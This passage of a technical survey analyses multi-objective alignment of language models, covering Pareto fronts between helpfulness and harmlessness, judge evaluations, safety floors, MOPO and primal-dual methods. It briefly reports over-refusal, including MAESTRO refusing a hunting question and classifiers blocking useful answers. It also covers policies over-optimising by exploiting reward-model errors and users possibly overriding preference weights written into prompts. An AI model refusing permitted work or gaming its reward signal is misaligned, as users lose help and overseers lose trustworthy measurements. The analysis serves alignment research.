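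Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of harmlessness. Under its instructions, the judge takes points off for needless refusals and preaching. The reward model learned from Bai and colleagues' comparisons, which did less to train it to penalise evasive answers. The judge's scores may be closer to what users want, but they also depend on how the researchers worded the instructions.

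These ratings cover only equal weights. Tan and colleagues also plot their fronts using scores from the same reward models they used in training, and they acknowledge that without a standard test it is hard to tell a real front from overfitting to those models.

In Chen and colleagues' plots, RACO's fronts showed a better trade-off in every model configuration, but GPT-5.1's verdicts were less clear. At least six of RACO's 24 win rates across four models and three weightings were below 50%. The lowest was 43%, less than two standard errors below an even split, so these results may be ties.

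The judge's instructions put harmlessness first at every weighting, even when the user cared mostly about helpfulness. Chen and colleagues use this to explain some of the lower win rates, because at high harmlessness weights RACO gave up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness. A judge with fixed priorities can only measure how well each policy serves those priorities, so a judge used to evaluate a front should rate each objective separately or take the user's weights into account.

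RACO trains without a reward model, so the models that score its answers were never training targets. This removes the most direct route to over-optimisation, but the scoring models may still share biases with the training labels.

All of these checks use automated judges. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also calls for human judgements kept separate from training, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. Estimating one win rate with a standard error of three percentage points takes about 280 human comparisons, so evaluating a whole front with five weightings, five baselines and separate ratings for two objectives would take about 14,000. Testing only the two ends and the middle of the front against the strongest baseline would take about 1,700, and would cover the places where over-optimisation seems most likely.

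### Objectives outside the reward vector

Hypervolume can rise while an unmeasured objective gets worse. Suppose training raises a policy's helpfulness and harmlessness from 0.6 each to 0.7 each, but lowers its truthfulness from 0.8 to 0.5. With the reference point at zero, hypervolume over helpfulness and harmlessness rises from 0.36 to 0.49. If truthfulness is included, hypervolume falls from 0.288 to 0.245. The new policy dominates the old one only when truthfulness is left out.

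*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect in image generation. Training only on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches its text, improved two measures of that match but lowered two measures of human preference, which were also automated.

Accuracy needs its own check because moving along a front between harmlessness and helpfulness should not change the facts in an answer, but in Tan and colleagues' samples it does. According to PLC's answer at a weight of 0.6, most flight attendants have 120 hours of training before they work on an aircraft. According to its answer at 0.7, they need at least 12 weeks, which would be about 480 hours of full-time training.

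When a user asked whether to skip paying a ticket, GAPO's model said there was a warrant out for the user's arrest. PLC's model first agreed that ticket costs were unfair and best avoided, then recommended paying all fees required by law. The researchers present PLC's samples as constructive advice. Neither training objective directly measures whether an answer is true or consistent.

Developers can add an objective for every quality that might suffer, but each new reward model brings its own errors. They can also keep some measures out of training and use them only to check the finished policies. They could then see a drop in accuracy at one end of the front, using a measure that training had no chance to exploit.

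### Averages and rare failures

A reward vector contains only averages, so a policy with a harmlessness score of 0.95 could be one whose answers all have a mild fault and score 0.95, or one where 19 answers in 20 score 1 and the other fails completely and scores 0. Both policies occupy the same point on the front and contribute equally to hypervolume, but the second could do serious damage.

In Tan and colleagues' tests on the 8-billion-parameter model, GAPO had a higher average harmlessness score than the harmlessness specialist, but the specialist may be the safer model. The judge's scores averaged 8.87 for GAPO, with a standard deviation of 2.06, and 8.71 for the specialist, with a standard deviation of 1.66. Scores cannot exceed 10, so a wide spread around a high average requires some low scores. GAPO's figures imply that at least 1.6% of its answers scored 5 or lower, a range that the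 judge's instructions describe as problematic or worse. The specialist's figures are possible without any answers scoring that low.

Researchers could report the share of answers below a fixed score, or the average of the worst 5%. In the example with a 0.95 average, the worst 5% would average 0.95 for the first policy and 0 for the second. Very rare failures also take more prompts to detect. If a policy fails once in 1,000 answers, a test with 500 prompts has a 61% chance of finding no failures, and about 3,000 prompts are needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Adversarial prompts can find failures sooner, but the failure rate on them does not measure how often ordinary users would see one.

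### Larger models and more objectives

Most of the evidence comes from small models. He and Maghsudi tested models with 125 million to 7 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues used models with 4 to 8 billion. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that its method dominates the baselines in experiments on 1.3-billion-parameter models. Most experiments also involve only two or three objectives.

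Over-optimisation could become less severe as systems grow. Gao and colleagues found that it changes smoothly with the size of the reward model, and Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models were better at handling helpfulness and harmlessness data together. But a more capable policy may also be better at finding a reward model's errors. Researchers would have to test which effect is stronger at the scale in question.

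Tan and colleagues' results give little guidance on the effect of model size. The judge gave PLC an average of 7.56 on the 1-billion-parameter model and 7.49 on the 8-billion-parameter model, a difference well within the sampling error. Either the larger model gained nothing from its size under this training, or the test could not detect the gain. Both this paper and Lee and colleagues' limit answers to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so their fronts provide little evidence about long answers and even less about systems that carry out tasks with tools.

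Adding objectives may also make a model harder to steer. Tan and colleagues measure preference compliance as the cosine similarity between the preference vector and the rewards delivered, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Compliance stayed above 0.9 with two objectives on BeaverTails, but they report only that it exceeded 0.75 with three objectives on HH-RLHF. The datasets differ, so the third objective may not explain the lower figure. Adding objectives one at a time on the same dataset, and scoring every front with judges kept out of training, would separate the effect of more objectives from that of the dataset.

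## Who picks the point on the front, and should safety be tradable?

A Pareto front shows which trade-offs are available, but someone has to choose one, and Pareto optimality rules out very little. In the earlier two-response example, a full answer scores (3, 0) on helpfulness and harmlessness and a refusal scores (0, 2). A policy that refuses every request is Pareto-optimal, and so is one that always gives the full answer, even though its harmlessness is as low as possible.

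A policy that dominates another on reward scores can still leave some of the people affected worse off. Suppose a new policy raises average helpfulness from 0.8 to 0.9 for 90% of users, lowers it from 0.6 to 0.2 for the other 10%, and leaves harmlessness unchanged. Average helpfulness across all users rises from 0.78 to 0.83, so the new policy dominates the old one even though it is much worse for that 10%. A model can also harm people who never use it, and the front accounts for that harm only as far as the harmlessness reward model reflects it.

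### Ways of choosing

A developer can set one preference vector for everyone. One organisation is then responsible for the choice and has only one policy to test, but a nurse asking about lethal doses gets the same balance of objectives as a teenager asking the same question.

With a preference-conditioned model, users can set the weights themselves. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) object that people seldom state explicit weights, and ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean. The two-response example supports their objection, since a helpfulness weight of 0.4 left the base policy unchanged.

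People can avoid the numbers by reading sample answers from several finished policies and picking the policy whose answers they prefer. In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues propose a framework that adjusts this selection after training as users' preferences shift. Since the policies already exist, a user who changes their mind doesn't need a new training run.

A system could also infer the weights from feedback. If a user judges by weighted sums and prefers the full answer at (3, 0) to the refusal at (0, 2), their helpfulness weight must be above 0.4. If they also prefer a third response at (2, 1.8) to the full answer, that weight must be below about 0.64. Real choices are less consistent, so the system would need more choices and a model of the noise, such as Bradley-Terry.

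However users express their preferences, they mostly report what they want for themselves. That is usually enough to set the level of humour or brevity, because a bad choice mostly affects the user, but a model that explains how to build a weapon puts other people at risk.

### When users can set the weight on safety

Lee and colleagues illustrate MAESTRO's prompt format with "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful. How can I make a bomb?" They present it as an advantage that users can specify any weights, which means a user could set the weight for harmlessness to zero.

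Even an 80% weight on harmlessness is less reassuring than it sounds, because a weight is not a probability of refusing. In the two-response example, the base policy gives the full answer 80% of the time. Training with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 and β = 1 lowers that rate only to 60%, while with β = 0.1 the model almost never gives the full answer. These figures don't describe MAESTRO.

If all the weight goes on harmlessness, someone who wants protection from dangerous answers may also lose useful ones, as when MAESTRO refused the hunting question.

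A developer could let users move the harmlessness weight only between, say, 0.5 and 1. This would prevent the most extreme requests, but a minimum weight doesn't guarantee a minimum level of harmlessness, as the 60% figure shows. MAESTRO's preferences are also ordinary text in the prompt, so a developer would have to check whether users can override them by writing a second set of weights into their question.

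### A floor instead of a weight

The constrained approach sets a minimum score, or floor, for one objective and maximises another:

maximise R₁(π) − β KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to R₂(π) ≥ b

Here R₁ and R₂ could be average helpfulness and average harmlessness, and b is the floor. To solve the problem, we add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ, which can't be negative:

R₁(π) + λ[R₂(π) − b] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

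λ has to rise if the policy misses the floor, and it is zero if training on r₁ alone already meets the floor. For a given λ, this is ordinary RLHF with r₁ + λr₂ as the reward, so the multiplier acts as a weight on r₂. Dividing the objective by 1 + λ gives weights of 1/(1 + λ) on r₁ and λ/(1 + λ) on r₂, with a KL coefficient of β/(1 + λ).

In the two-response example with β = 1, different floors on harmlessness give the following results:

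| Floor | Full answers | Average helpfulness | Multiplier | Equivalent helpfulness weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 2.96 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 2.25 | 1.64 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 1.50 | 2.19 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 25% | 0.75 | 2.74 | 0.27 |
| 1.9 | 5% | 0.15 | 3.67 | 0.21 |

Moving the floor towards 2 traces the front. At each point, the multiplier gives the rate at which helpfulness, minus the KL penalty, falls as the floor rises. At a floor of 1.0, a small increase in the floor lowers that quantity by 2.19 times the increase. Setting the floor below the maximum allows some harm in return for helpfulness, so this approach trades safety too.

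Unlike fixed weights, a harmlessness floor gives the same policy when the helpfulness scores are scaled up or down. If the helpfulness reward model doubled all its scores, a policy trained with equal weights would give the full answer 97% of the time instead of 87%. With a floor of 1.0, the multiplier would adjust and the share would stay at 50%. But harmlessness above the floor adds nothing to the objective, so whenever extra harmlessness reduces helpfulness, the best policy only just meets the floor. The floor's value also depends on the harmlessness scale, whose zero is arbitrary.

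In principle, a floor on harmlessness can select a point in a dent of the front. If three policies score (0.9, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.9) on helpfulness and harmlessness, the balanced one is the most helpful policy that meets a floor of 0.4, although no weighted sum of the two scores ranks it first. Training with a multiplier λ would still miss it, because for any fixed λ the best policy is one of the two specialists. A random mixture that uses the harmless specialist 29% of the time and the helpful one otherwise just meets the floor on average, with an average helpfulness of 0.7, but 71% of the time it uses a policy with a harmlessness of only 0.2.

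### Floors on how often people prefer an answer

MOPO, a method from Agnihotri and colleagues, applies floors directly to people's comparisons, without reward models. It maximizes the average probability that people prefer the new policy's answer to a comparison policy's answer on the main objective, and sets floors on the same probability for the other objectives. A floor of 0.5 on harmlessness requires the new policy to win at least half of the harmlessness comparisons on average. This is easier to interpret than a floor in reward points, but it only sets a standard relative to the comparison policy. If that policy gives bomb instructions, the new policy can meet the floor by giving equally harmful ones.

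Agnihotri and colleagues criticise weighted sums for hiding corner cases, but their own closed-form solution depends on a weighted sum, the main preference probability plus each of the others times its multiplier. For the concave problem they state, sweeping the weights and adjusting the KL coefficient to match would reach the same policies.

Win rates estimated from limited data contain errors, so MOPO is designed to apply each floor to a pessimistic estimate. This estimate is the lowest average win rate across all reweightings of the data within a KL divergence of ε from the original. For example, if each comparison is either won or lost, the measured win rate is 0.50 and ε is 0.02, the estimate is about 0.40. However, the training loss printed in the paper has the wrong sign inside an exponential, so as written it gives the highest average, about 0.60. A policy could then pass a floor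 of 0.55 even though its pessimistic estimate is only about 0.40. The code may use the correct sign.

Developers also have to choose the floors. Agnihotri's dissertation, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, proves a condition under which a floor leads to a Pareto-optimal policy. Some points already on the front score lower than the starting policy on the constrained objective, and the condition is met if the floor is at or above the highest of those scores. The dissertation calls this overly conservative, because it can exclude many Pareto-optimal policies, and computationally demanding, because it requires sorting all the policies again at every step.

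An exact solver would not need that condition if the KL penalty counts as part of the main objective, because the constrained problem then has only one solution. Any policy that dominated that solution would also meet the floors and do at least as well on the main objective, so it would have to be the same policy.

In practice, MOPO resets each floor at regular intervals to a fixed fraction of an earlier policy's score, which limits how quickly an objective can get worse but doesn't set a fixed minimum level of safety. Suppose the fraction is 0.9, the harmlessness win rate starts at 0.50, and the policy falls to the floor in every interval. The first floor is 0.45 and the fifth is about 0.30. MOPO also replaces the base policy at each reset, so the KL penalty doesn't keep the policy close to the original model either.

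A second version of MOPO replaces the multiplier with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows as the policy approaches the floor. In effect, the multiplier becomes σ divided by the margin above the floor, where σ is a small number that shrinks during training. With σ = 0.1, a margin of 0.5 gives a multiplier of 0.2, and a margin of 0.05 gives 2. The multiplier stops rising at 10, when the margin reaches 0.01. According to the dissertation, this version is not guaranteed to converge for language models.

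### How well MOPO does

Agnihotri and colleagues tested models ranging from phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters, to Llama-3.1-8B. On phi-1.5, they traced whole fronts by varying the floor. They report that these fronts matched or beat those of two baselines, PARM, which steers with a small reward model, and RiC, which steers with target scores in the prompt.

The dissertation gives average rewards for larger models on a normalised scale. On Zephyr-7B, the multiplier version of MOPO scored 0.53 for helpfulness and 0.51 for harmlessness, while PARM scored 0.45 and 0.48. On Mistral-7B, both methods scored 0.47 for harmlessness. PARM scored 0.48 for helpfulness and MOPO scored 0.45, a difference well within the spread of the five runs.

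With three objectives on Zephyr-7B, MOPO scored 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humour and 0.17 for harmlessness. PARM scored 0.31, 0.17 and 0.23. The paper describes MOPO's trade-off as the most balanced, but its scores are further apart than PARM's and its harmlessness score is lower. A method built around floors, like MOPO, protects an objective only up to the level of its floor.

The evaluation is limited because automated reward models supply all the scores and each point on the phi-1.5 fronts is an average over one cluster of prompts. The dissertation leaves a rigorous theoretical analysis of MOPO to future work.

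### Keeping the multiplier steady

Most constrained methods find the multiplier λ by alternating between two steps. They update the policy for the current λ, then raise λ if the policy misses the floor or lower it if the policy exceeds it. Researchers call these primal-dual methods because the policy is the primal variable and λ is the dual variable. The updates can keep overshooting. When the policy answers too freely, λ rises until the policy refuses too often, and then λ falls again.

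*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows the problem in a simple game where one player changes x to raise the product xy and the other changes y to lower it. The solution is (0, 0). If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, each step moves them about 0.5% further from it, and after 1,000 steps they are 145 times as far away as when they started. The standard guarantees for such methods cover the average of all the steps, but developers deploy the last policy, which can miss the floor even when the average meets it.

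The optimistic version adds a prediction of the next gradient to each update. For the multiplier, Li and colleagues use twice the current gradient minus the previous one. If the policy missed the floor by 0.3 at the last step and misses it by 0.2 now, the update uses 2 × 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1. The shortfall is already shrinking, so λ rises less and is less likely to overshoot.

Their main theorem assumes that at least one policy exceeds every floor by some margin, that rewards are bounded, and that the base policy gives every response at least a fixed minimum probability. If training can choose any probability distribution and computes each update exactly, the last policy and multipliers converge to the solution, and a bound on their distance from it shrinks by a constant factor each step. In the two-response example, the first assumption holds for any floor below 2.

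For a neural network, the theory guarantees only that the last policy ends up near the solution. The distance depends on the error in each update and on the minimum response probability, which is tiny for text. For example, a 100-token response with an average log-probability of −1 per token has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Larger batches reduce sampling error, but they don't reduce the error that arises when the network can't represent the exact update.

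Li and colleagues also tested a problem with two responses, where the first may appear at most 30% of the time. The best solution is the base policy, which already gives the first response 30% of the time. With step sizes of 0.6 and β = 0.05, the optimistic method converged, but the standard one kept oscillating. However, a linear approximation near the solution suggests that the standard method would also converge if the multiplier's step size were cut to 0.2.

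The language model experiment has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on about 27,000 prompts, using the helpfulness and safety models from the 2023 *Safe RLHF* project. The optimistic method met the safety floor with competitive helpfulness, while the standard method ended with worse safety. But they deliberately chose large step sizes that made the standard method unstable. They also applied the prediction only to the multiplier and trained the policy with PPO, so they didn't run the exact algorithm in the theorem. The test scores came from the same kind of proxy models as the training signal. The results support the claim that the optimistic method tolerates large steps better, but a comparison with a carefully tuned standard method would be more useful to a developer.

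### Floors hold on average

All these floors apply to averages, so individual answers can fall below them. The dissertation reports a test in which MOPO had to keep response lengths within a range, and the mean length stayed inside it. If the range were 60 to 90 tokens, a policy that alternated between 50-token and 100-token answers would average 75 and pass, even though every answer would be outside it.

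Even a very high floor on average harmlessness may permit dangerous answers, because averages can hide rare failures. If 5% of prompts ask for dangerous help, and safe answers score 1 for harmlessness and unsafe ones 0, a floor of 0.999 still allows a policy to answer one dangerous request in 50. The developer could set a separate floor for dangerous prompts so that ordinary prompts don't dilute the failures, but that floor would also be an average and could still hide rare ones.

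As a stricter rule, the developer could run a safety classifier on every answer and block those it rejects, however helpful they are. This depends on the classifier judging individual answers correctly, and its false alarms add refusals. With 950 ordinary prompts and 50 dangerous ones, a classifier that wrongly rejects 2% of safe answers would block 19 useful answers, even if it caught every dangerous one.

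### Dividing the choice between developers and users

The argument for safety floors is strongest when the user isn't the person at risk. A user who asks for bomb instructions shouldn't be able to decide how much the victims' safety counts. But whoever sets the floor can make mistakes too. A floor set too high leads to needless refusals, and no policy can meet one set above the best achievable score. A developer could train at several floors, measure dangerous answers and needless refusals on separate sets of prompts, and use both rates to choose a floor. The developer would still have to judge how many useful answers to give up to prevent one dangerous answer.

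The argument for weights is that a single policy can't meet everyone's legitimate needs. Users can reasonably choose between humour and detail, or between a short answer and a thorough one, and weights let them change their minds without waiting for a developer. Some choices about risk also belong to the user. For example, an adult who wants frank information about a dangerous sport is mostly accepting the risk for themselves.

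Li and colleagues' formulation divides the objectives into a group that the policy maximises using a preference vector and a group that must each meet a minimum value. Users could set the weights in the first group while the developer sets the minimums in the second.

In a preference-conditioned model, the multiplier needed to enforce a harmlessness floor depends on the user's weights. In the two-response example, a user who puts all the weight on helpfulness needs a multiplier of 2.19 to meet a floor of 1.0. If another user splits the weight equally between helpfulness and brevity, and both responses are equally brief, helpfulness counts half as much and a multiplier of 1.44 is enough. If the model used 1.44 for everyone, the first user would get the full answer 82% of the time, and the average harmlessness of that user's responses would be 0.36, below the floor.

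A floor on the average over all users wouldn't reveal this, because cautious users could offset the shortfall. The developer would have to train a multiplier that varies with the preference vector, then check the floor at each setting users can choose, including the extremes.
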